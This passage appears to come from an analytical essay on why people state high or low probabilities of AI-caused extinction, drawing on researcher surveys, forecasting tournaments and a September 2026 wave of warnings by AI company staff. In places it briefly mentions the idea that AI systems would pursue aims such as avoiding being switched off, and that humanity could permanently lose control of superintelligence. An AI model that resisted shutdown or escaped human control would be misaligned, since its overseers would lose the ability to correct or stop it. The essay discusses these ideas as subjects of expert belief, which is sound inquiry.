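The first mean is about three times what AI researchers gave in response to a similar question in a 2023 survey. The audience had little apparent reason to exaggerate, since Soares had not yet spoken, the poll was anonymous, and few of them can have had a career in AI safety to protect (about half worked outside universities and another 15% had retired). The simplest explanation is that people who already feared AI were more likely to spend an evening hearing about it. Kestin and Soares also give this explanation, and add that the assumption of unimpeded development may have raised the answers. Under that assumption, nobody outside the companies intervenes, whereas most forecasts of doom allow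 for intervention.

An invented town shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Suppose 60% of its adults put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, another 30% put it at 30%, and the remaining 10% put it at 80%. The average is 20%. Now suppose that a person's chance of attending a lecture on the subject is proportional to her estimate, so that someone at 80% is sixteen times as likely to go as someone at 5%. The audience will then consist of 15% who say 5%, 45% who say 30% and 40% who say 80%, with an average of about 46%. In general, if the town's average is m and the variance of its estimates is v, the audience's average is

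m + v/m.

Here m is 20 and v is 525, which gives 20 + 26 = 46. The more the town disagrees, the more its lecture audience will exaggerate the town's level of worry. If members of the audience then apply for jobs in AI safety, again in proportion to their estimates, the applicants will average about 64%. That is more than three times the town's average, and nobody has changed their mind or misreported it. (The inputs are made up, so the closeness of 46% to the Harvard figure means nothing.)

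The change after the talk is harder to interpret. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Those who had heard little about the subject before raised their answers by 12 points on average. Among the ten who called themselves experts, the average fell by 4 points, but only because two of them lowered their answers. Newcomers had the most to learn from the arguments, but they may also have been the most willing to give the answer that seemed expected. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report more worry, and that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. They take the rise in confidence as a sign that people really changed their beliefs, but this is weak evidence, since someone who wanted to please the speaker could also claim to be more certain.

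Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew it. This is weak evidence that studying the arguments does not make people more worried, because the attendees chose to come. People who know nothing about AI risk but still go to hear that everyone will die may be unusually anxious to begin with, while specialists may go to most talks of this kind.

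AI companies may select their staff in a similar way. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as science fiction. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, he suggests that they appeal to the leading companies because they help to "recruit certain types of folks". If he is right, those recruits will believe the high numbers they give, even if the people who recruited them do not. But sceptics have worked at these companies too. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian summary of BBC interviews, describes people, some of whom answered the BBC with "Lol", who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and doubted the warnings of extinction.

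### The search for arguments

In his 2023 essay *My Highly Personal Skepticism Braindump on Existential Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why very high estimates, such as 80% by 2070, made him uneasy, though he still thought the risk was important. He worried that a small, intelligent community had put a great deal of effort into arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into counterarguments. He also worried that the case for doom depends on long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts, which should make people less certain of the conclusion. He thought the community also had problems with how its members form beliefs.

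Only the last of these could owe much to concern for reputation, and even then sincere deference could do the same damage. The lopsided search and the imperfect concepts would mislead even someone who read the community's best work alone and never told anyone their conclusion.

A lopsided search for arguments can greatly shift a reader's estimate, even if every argument she hears is sound and she weighs each one correctly. Suppose there are twenty good arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, ten on each side, and each should multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. A reader who starts at 10% and hears all twenty should end at 10%, because they cancel out. But if the community has found eight of the ten arguments for danger and only two of the ten against, six arguments for danger have nothing to offset them. They multiply her starting odds of 1:9 by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which raises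 her estimate to 56%.

She could correct for this if she knew how hard each side had looked for arguments, but she can't tell whether the missing arguments are undiscovered or don't exist. The bias could also make catastrophe seem less likely, because AI companies can pay far more people to find reasons for going ahead than the safety community can pay to find reasons for stopping.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many recent predictions of early AGI rest on narratives, improvised models and mistaken reasoning. The post uses "evidence" in the sense of evidence-based policy, and almost any forecast about an unprecedented technology fails that standard, including forecasts of safety. It is also about when AGI will arrive, and a person can expect AGI soon without expecting it to kill anyone. But if vivid stories spread faster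 than dull objections, readers will hear more of the stories, which is how the woman in the example came to believe the probability was 56%.

### Is doom a sales pitch?

Critics of the AI companies suspect a commercial motive. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that people in the industry talk about extinction to make their work seem supremely important and worth huge sums. Andrew Ng, who helped launch Google Brain, made a similar charge at a conference in New Delhi. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he thinks companies use such warnings to get publicity, convince investors that their technology is powerful, and persuade governments to restrict the free models that compete with theirs. The investor Steve Eisman, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science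 Fiction Than Science’*, believes the companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and want a crisis that will lead to regulation that protects them.

These motives do not all favour the same number. Almost any frightening figure will get headlines. Investors like to hear that a product is powerful, but not that its makers will probably lose control of it. A company that wants costly licensing rules needs a risk high enough to justify licences but not a ban. An executive with all of these aims might say 10 or 25%, but would be unlikely to say 95%. Amodei's 25% fits these motives well, but it would also fit if he simply believed it.

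In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real. He argues that warnings can help sell the product anyway, "intentional or not", because customers will assume that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also handle everyday tasks like email. This may well be true, but warnings could have that effect whether or not the speaker's private estimate is lower. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders came to believe it, in which case their estimates would be too high but sincere.

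However, the warnings also hurt the companies that make them. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses while OpenAI and Anthropic need rapid growth to justify their valuations and are preparing to sell shares to the public. It concludes that if this is marketing, it has failed badly. A company that warns of extinction also risks offending a president who has called fears about AI a hoax. After a lesser disaster, it would struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen serious harm.

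Such costs make a warning more believable only if they are higher for people who don't mean it, as the costs of schooling are for weaker applicants in Spence's model. They probably are, to some extent, because an executive who loses money through a pause gets something in return if he thinks the pause might save his life. But companies can also misjudge their interests, and may have expected their warnings to bring publicity but not hearings.

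An employee's interests can differ from the company's. Big Technology argues that speaking out is good marketing for whistleblowers, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers from lobby groups, but adds that this does not invalidate their warnings. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that one post in Jacob Coxon's resignation thread drew more than 24 million views. Coxon also faced false statements about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends him against both and values the thread as testimony about how people at the two companies think, but rejects the prediction that AI will end humanity by 2030.

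The warnings also predate the products. Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014, years before companies were selling today's AI chatbots. The idea therefore didn't begin as a sales pitch, though the dates don't explain why a particular executive repeats it now.

### Up in one room and down in another

Coxon's account conflicts with the marketing charge. In a post reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If so, they seem to understate their worry in public. But they might also exaggerate it in private, since a calm executive at a company where many people are frightened may want to show colleagues that he takes the danger seriously.

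Suppose an executive tells his colleagues 35% and a newspaper 15% for the same event over the same period. His colleagues would most like to hear 45%, and the newspaper's readers, who include investors, would most like to hear 5%. In the earlier model of conformity, where λ is the weight a speaker gives to his reputation, three different executives would give these answers.

| Private estimate | λ with colleagues | λ with the press | Tells colleagues | Tells the press |
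|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0 | 2 | 35% | 15% |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 35% | 15% |
| 15% | 2 | 0 | 35% | 15% |

The first gives his real estimate at work and a lower one to the press, as Coxon believes. The second adds ten points to his estimate at work and subtracts ten for the press. The third gives the press his real estimate and exaggerates at work, as the overstatement hypothesis predicts. A colleague who heard both answers would probably think all three were understating their estimates in public, because she would assume they were honest at work. A sceptical investor who trusted the newspaper interview would accuse all three of exaggerating to please their colleagues.

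If we knew that the executive cared equally about both audiences, and knew which number each favoured, we could work out that his private estimate was 25%, but in practice we know neither.

A junior employee and the chief executive of the same company may feel the two pressures in different proportions. The employee seldom speaks to the press and depends on her colleagues for promotion, so any distortion in her stated estimates should come mostly from them. The chief executive has less to fear from colleagues and much more from investors. Even if both privately believed 25%, she might say 35% and he might say 15%. An outsider could then easily conclude that the people closest to the technology are more frightened than the people who run the company.

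## What surveys of AI researchers show

Since 2016, several teams have sent anonymous surveys to people who publish on AI, most of whom have no tie to the safety community. These respondents have much less reason to please anyone than an executive who gives colleagues one probability of catastrophe and the press another. Their answers show how far researchers agree when their colleagues can't see what they write, though not what they would say aloud.

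### Nearly 2,800 anonymous answers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey. Grace's team found email addresses for about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and eventually offered nearly all of them $50 to take part. The team promised to anonymise the results. Of the people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied.

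Almost all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In one, they were to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). In the other, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The team randomly assigned three versions of this second question.

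| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, if machines outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 14% |

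The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reexamined the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

Some participants agreed to be thanked by name, including Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who have both stated estimates in public. The paper does not link names to answers, so outsiders cannot check whether the two men's survey answers match their public estimates.

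### How a median can double

In the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many scientists signed two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI. In 2022, researchers had put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023 they brought that date forward to 2047, but their estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment hardly changed. If researchers had been adjusting their beliefs to whatever had become respectable to say, those estimates should have risen that year. But only 149 people answered the general question about these outcomes in 2022, so a change of three percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

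AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general question, the median estimate of the chance of doom was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median had doubled in little more than a year, while the mean had risen by two percentage points, so a newspaper could truthfully report either a large change or a small one.

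The median can jump while the mean barely moves because people favour round numbers. Suppose that of 101 researchers, 35 say 1%, 17 say 5%, 24 say 10% and 25 say 50%. The median is the 51st answer from lowest to highest, which is 5%, and the mean is 15.9%. If two of the people who said 5% switch to 10%, the 51st answer becomes 10%. The median doubles, but the mean rises only to 16.0%.

The real answers cluster in the same way. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace mentions that the 45th percentile in 2023 was 5%, the same as the median, so everyone between those two points gave the same answer. The median reaches 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. The share who did so was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 for the three wordings combined. If a few respondents in every hundred had answered differently, the median could have moved between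 5% and 10%.

Chance could also explain part of the rise in the mean. If about half of the respondents in 2024 received the general question, as in 2023, and their answers varied about as much, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about one percentage point. The observed rise of 2.1 points is about twice what chance would typically produce, so a small real increase is likely, though the lower response rate could also have caused the rise.

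The anonymous answers also suggest that 10% is a common public estimate because people round, since respondents cluster at 5% and 10% even when they gain no reputation by choosing those numbers. Convention could still play a part, because someone who has often heard "10%" may write it down without thinking about who will read it.

### The effect of the question

One of the three versions of the question asked about human extinction caused by future AI advances, and another asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 points higher and a median twice as high. The same thing happened in 2022. The team assigned the versions at random, and a difference of this size would rarely arise by chance, so the wording probably caused it. Naming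 a way for the disaster to happen may make it easier to imagine.

The question about five outcomes shows a larger effect among the same people. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%, although they were asked to assume that machines will surpass people, and the outcomes were not limited to extinction or disempowerment. Both features of the question should have raised the answers above 16%. But people who must divide 100% among five outcomes see four alternatives that a question about extinction alone doesn't list.

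In a 2019 survey by another team, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median respondent gave a 2% probability to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts survey of 2016. In the 2019 survey, 11% of respondents gave a probability of zero to every outcome that was neutral or worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, found the largest wording effect. It gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way, which is about the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

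This raises the possibility that AI researchers who write 5% mean something like "very unlikely". AI Impacts replies that a person whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and they can't all have meant a minuscule chance. If thinking about other rare events lowered people's estimates so drastically, those who had thought most about the subject should give the lowest numbers, but they give slightly higher ones than the others. These are good reasons to think that most respondents meant roughly what they wrote, though nobody seems to have tried the lightning examples on AI researchers, which would be a more direct test.

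It is also unclear what outcome the respondents had in mind. Grace lists this among the survey's main weaknesses, because "disempowerment" could cover many futures in which people survive, and some respondents commented on dangers other than extinction. The percentages therefore should not be quoted as the risk that everyone dies.

Surveys that define catastrophe differently produce far higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts in late 2025. They thought that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if things continued as usual. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a severe hurricane can cost that much.

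### Do worried people answer more often?

Critics have objected that the AI Impacts surveys promote alarm. Grace belongs to a community that worries about AI, Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 survey, and the questions mention human extinction. People who already fear AI might also be more likely to answer and finish the survey than people who find the subject silly.

Grace answers these points in her FAQ. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit in disgust at the mention of extinction. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. She also says that money for this work was easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce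 it to please funders.

The last argument rests mostly on her own account of her motives. AI Impacts has the data to check her point about the order of the questions. If reading about extinction makes people more alarmed, the half who first read about misinformation should have given different answers from the other half.

The best evidence that worried researchers did not skew the survey comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Among those who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought so little about the danger probably did not take the survey to warn others about it. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest, so safety researchers can have been only a small part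 of the sample.

Differences in who replies could distort the mean more than the median, because the mean depends heavily on the people with the highest estimates. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers who would answer 10% or more are twice as likely to reply as the rest. The 51% who gave such answers in 2024 would then represent only about 34% of the researchers invited. The median would fall below 10%, but about a third of those invited would still put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 10% or more.

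Other differences in who replied were smaller or pointed the opposite way. Women replied about two thirds as often as the average and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and their median was 10%, compared with 5% for Europeans and North Americans. Respondents in a perfectly balanced sample might therefore have been slightly more worried. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who did not want to take part why. Only twelve explained, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected such research to have.

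According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journals where it finds people to survey. Jacob Coxon claimed to describe these researchers' private fears, so the surveys can't confirm or refute his account.

### When researchers name their own worries

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. When asked an open question about their worries, only about 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This seems to be the opposite of what AI Impacts found, so someone could quote the UCL survey to reassure the public or the AI Impacts survey to alarm it.

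The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Asked what worries them about their house, most homeowners will mention the damp or the mortgage. Few will mention a fire, but many would still put its probability well above zero and buy insurance. Similarly, a researcher may put a 10% chance on an AI catastrophe at some unknown date and worry more about a harm she expects next year.

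The AI Impacts surveys contain the same contrast. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought false information spread with the help of AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Similarly, in a much smaller survey that the outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026, most of the 103 researchers saw the greatest dangers in how people use AI and in its effects on society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a system able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. They answered just after a month of alarming news, so their level of worry may have been unusual.

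However, the difference in the questions may not explain the whole gap. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 26% of respondents put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more. If the two surveys' samples were similar, at least seven out of eight of these people would have named something else as their main worry, although one might expect someone who sees a one in four chance of such an outcome to name it.

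The respondents to the two surveys may not have resembled each other. Grace puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and complains that its organisers chose the population in a way outsiders can't follow and excluded 20% of the completed answers. She is comparing a rival's work with her own, and AI Impacts later removed 23% of its own replies in 2024, though it did so because those people should not have been invited. Respondents may also not take their own percentages very seriously, or many may think of disempowerment as too slow and vague to fear.

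Social pressure could contribute as well. A question that asks for the probability of extinction presents the idea as normal, and the respondent only has to supply a number. A researcher who raises extinction unprompted has to write the words herself, and she may feel foolish even if nobody will know that she wrote them. She would have some reason to, because many researchers evidently associate worry about AI with ignorance. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 participants to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely.

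A survey could distinguish between these explanations by asking the same people both questions, with a random half answering the open one first. If people with high estimates still rarely named extinction when the open question came second, embarrassment about raising the subject would be a poor explanation, because the survey would already have raised it.

### Two camps

In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about the ideas behind stated probabilities of AI catastrophe. Their views fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the basic arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The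 least worried experts also tended to be the least familiar with such concepts.

A sceptical machine-learning researcher may therefore give a low number because he has never heard the argument, without considering what his colleagues would say. It is equally possible that people learn the vocabulary after they become worried, because they start reading and talking to other worried people. Knowing the term would then partly be a sign of belonging to that group, as knowing "p(doom)" was before 2023.

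The AI Impacts results suggest that people who have thought more about the subject give only modestly higher estimates. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. (A table in the 2023 preprint implies a much wider gap on the question about five outcomes, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. That figure can't be right, because the same preprint gives this group a median of 5% for that outcome.) The gap between 9% and 5% could arise because the arguments are persuasive, because worried people think about the subject more, or because people who read the safety community's work absorb its estimates.

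In 2025, Field and two colleagues also interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that AI would begin to improve itself at an explosive rate.

These interviews reach people whom the large surveys mostly miss, but the researchers are speaking to another person and may want to seem thoughtful about AI risk if they know the interviewer works on it. The division between company and university researchers is ambiguous in the same way as Field's two clusters. Each group may have its own norm about what a sensible person says, company researchers may have seen more capable systems, or people who expect explosive progress may prefer to work where they think it will happen.

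### Forecasters who did not converge

Surveys record what people believe at one moment, but in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people spent several months discussing their forecasts in teams, reading one another's reasons and revising their numbers. The participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

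If the participants had simply conformed, this gap would have closed. In the earlier example, where candid people each move halfway to the group's average, any difference shrinks to an eighth after three rounds. The tournament's participants had months to defer to one another, and whichever group was in the minority had the usual reasons to give way. The result is also evidence against the hope that people differ about AI risk only because they haven't heard the other side's arguments.

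People conform to those whose respect they want, so the gap between the superforecasters' and specialists' estimates could have persisted even if the members of each group were conforming to one another. Superforecasters have built their reputation on resisting dramatic stories, and one who announced a 20% chance of extinction might have looked like a poor forecaster. Some of the specialists had devoted their careers to preventing extinction. A better test of conformity would be whether the estimates within each group moved closer together after its members saw one another's answers, even when nobody had offered a new argument.

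The study of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and can see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This encourages them to reconsider, so agreement in the last round may reflect good arguments, deference or a wish not to stand out. The first-round answers are a better measure of independent opinion.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that FRI has since set up. Every month, FRI surveys highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel therefore includes some of the people missing from the AI Impacts sample. However, FRI picks prominent experts whom policymakers are likely to consult, and they may have more of a reputation to protect than the average author of a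 conference paper.

Experts and superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute often give similar forecasts for the near future. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. But experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, while superforecasters expected this in 2028.

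The superforecasters here expected faster progress than the experts did, although in 2022 a different group of superforecasters had been far less worried about extinction. So superforecasters do not simply doubt every bold claim about AI. Both groups can look up recent measurements of what AI systems can do, and they will soon find out whose forecasts of progress were right. They have nothing comparable to bring their estimates of extinction closer together. Agreement on questions that can be checked is not evidence of conformity, since good evidence would also produce it.

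The panel's experts don't seem to copy the industry's most prominent voices either. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Some of the panel's questions cannot be used to study private estimates. One of them, discussed under *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most resembled the rapid-progress scenario. Their average answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as the probability the experts gave to rapid progress, but corrected the wording after a reader objected.

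A panelist's own view can differ widely from her prediction of her peers' views. If she is 60% sure that progress will be rapid, but thinks most of her colleagues will be slow to admit it, she could honestly answer 23%. Questions of this kind help forecasters settle predictions that have no clear outcome, but they ask people to predict their peers' opinions, which a study of conformity has to separate from people's own.

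### What the spread rules out

The range of answers limits how strongly researchers can be conforming to a single number. In the earlier model, λ is the weight a person puts on others' approval relative to candour. If everyone in the 2023 survey had moved towards the group's average of 16% with λ = 1, every answer would have fallen between 8%, from someone who privately believed 0%, and 58%, from someone certain of catastrophe. But at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, and about one in twenty gave 70% or more.

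Much weaker pressure does not fit the survey answers either. With λ = 0.25, nobody could have answered below 3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the 2024 survey a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, a quarter were 25% or higher, and the highest was 100%. Some people may still have moved a long way towards the average, but most of those who gave extreme answers cannot have.

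Since the surveys were anonymous, this argument applies mainly to sincere deference, which follows the same formula. The wide spread of answers shows that deference has not led AI researchers as a whole to a common estimate. It is weaker evidence about falsification, because a professor who believes 40% but says 5% at conferences has no reason to write 5% on the form, so his answer would add to the spread.

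There is also some indirect evidence against widespread falsification. If researchers had long been shading their public estimates towards one number, many newcomers would have sincerely adopted it, as at Love Canal, and the anonymous answers would have converged over the years. Answers to the general question were about as widely spread in 2023 as in 2022. That is a short period, however, and few AI researchers discussed the probability of extinction in public before 2023, so such a process may have barely begun.

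A wide spread across the field is also compatible with complete conformity inside small groups. Suppose the field had three groups of equal size, and everyone in the first said 1%, everyone in the second said 10%, and everyone in the third said 40%. A survey would find a median of 10%, a mean of 17% and wide disagreement, even though the members of each group all agreed with each other. That median and mean are close to the real figures for 2024.

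Detecting pressure to conform would require comparing answers within a laboratory or research group with answers across them. The breakdowns that AI Impacts published for 2023 use much larger categories. Researchers in industry and in universities gave the same median estimate, 5%, but neither category is a group of close colleagues. The 2021 survey of safety researchers asked where people worked, and MIRI's staff were far more worried than OpenAI's. However, so few people answered that the results can't separate the effects of their friends' opinions, their reasons for joining and their own reasoning. A survey that could do so would need many answers from the same few organisations, but existing surveys have the least coverage of the leading AI companies, where colleagues work most closely together on the systems in question.

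## Did the disclosures of September 2026 form a cascade?

Surveys mostly miss the staff of the leading AI companies, but in September 2026 a few current and former employees spoke under their own names. Within three days, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, two who still worked there and one who had recently left all said that AI might kill everyone. Each could read what the others had posted, so this may have been a reputational cascade like those Kuran and Sunstein describe. But they may also have been reacting to the same alarming events. Or they may have been repeating what people in the field had said for years, and the public had only just started listening.

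### From a letter to a resignation

In July, employees of AI companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. A copy from late July has 1,171 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By 9 September the number had passed 1,300, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

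The statement does not mention extinction or give a probability, so someone with a p(doom) of 2% could sign it as easily as someone at 60%. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said people must coordinate to survive.

By early September, company leaders could express worry about AI without standing out. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed a letter in late August that called for collective action to prepare for superintelligence. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay published on 6 September that the time "calls for extreme caution".

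Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives voice fears in private that they tone down in the press. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure they were under.

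Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about superintelligence emerging when AI systems build better versions of themselves. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system.

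News reports disagree about how quickly he replied. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* reports that he confirmed Coxon's view minutes later, while Stanciuc reports that he did so the following day. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), an essay by a former colleague, links to both posts, and X numbers posts by time. The numbers in the links show that he replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's post, when it was still 8 September in California but already 9 September in Europe.

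Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, posted the same day in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board on 9 September. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he said he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance gradually, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate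 of the risk that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier, wrote in his 11 September essay that many of his former colleagues were terrified.

### Did those with the least to lose speak first?

If Granovetter's threshold model applies, the people who risk least should speak first, and each new speaker should make it safe for someone who risks more to speak. The last column of the table is partly guesswork.

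| When | Who | What the speaker risked |
|---|---|---|
| July | More than 1,000 employees and several company leaders | Little, because each was one name among many |
| 8 September | Coxon | Unvested Anthropic shares and a career in the industry |
| 83 minutes later | Hubinger | His standing with his employer |
| The same day | Marks | Much the same as Hubinger |
| By 10 September | Christiano | Good relations with the board he was joining |
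| By 10 September | Hinton | Very little, since he had left Google in 2023 |
| 11 September | Benton | Little, since he had already left Anthropic |

The order fits the model only loosely. A departing employee spoke first and two current ones followed, but Hinton and Benton had less to lose than Hubinger and spoke after him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk. Starting the sequence there would make him the first speaker, but an analyst who can choose the starting point can make almost any order fit.

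Coxon did not have the least to lose either. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised. However, most of his loss came from resigning, and the model concerns what people lose by speaking. Once he had decided to leave the industry altogether, he had much less to lose by posting about it.

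Hubinger's speed is also hard to explain with a threshold. If he was waiting for one colleague to speak, Mrinank Sharma had already done so in February, when he resigned from Anthropic with a warning that "the world is in peril". Yet Lichtenberg treats Hubinger's public support as something new. Perhaps Hubinger responded this time because Coxon had described what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm or deny, while Sharma's warning about the world did not invite an answer from them in the same way.

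A person may also have different thresholds for different statements. More than a thousand people had signed the July letter, so anyone reluctant to speak alone could join many others. But asking for policy tools alongside one's own chief executive is much safer than telling the public that one's employer might kill them. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by the morning after Coxon's post, so most of its growth since July probably came before he posted.

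Benton's statement is the clearest evidence that one disclosure led to another. He had planned to write about his departure at some point, and says Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. The resignation therefore affected when Benton spoke, and perhaps how much he said, but he does not suggest that it changed his view of the danger.

### Knowing that others know

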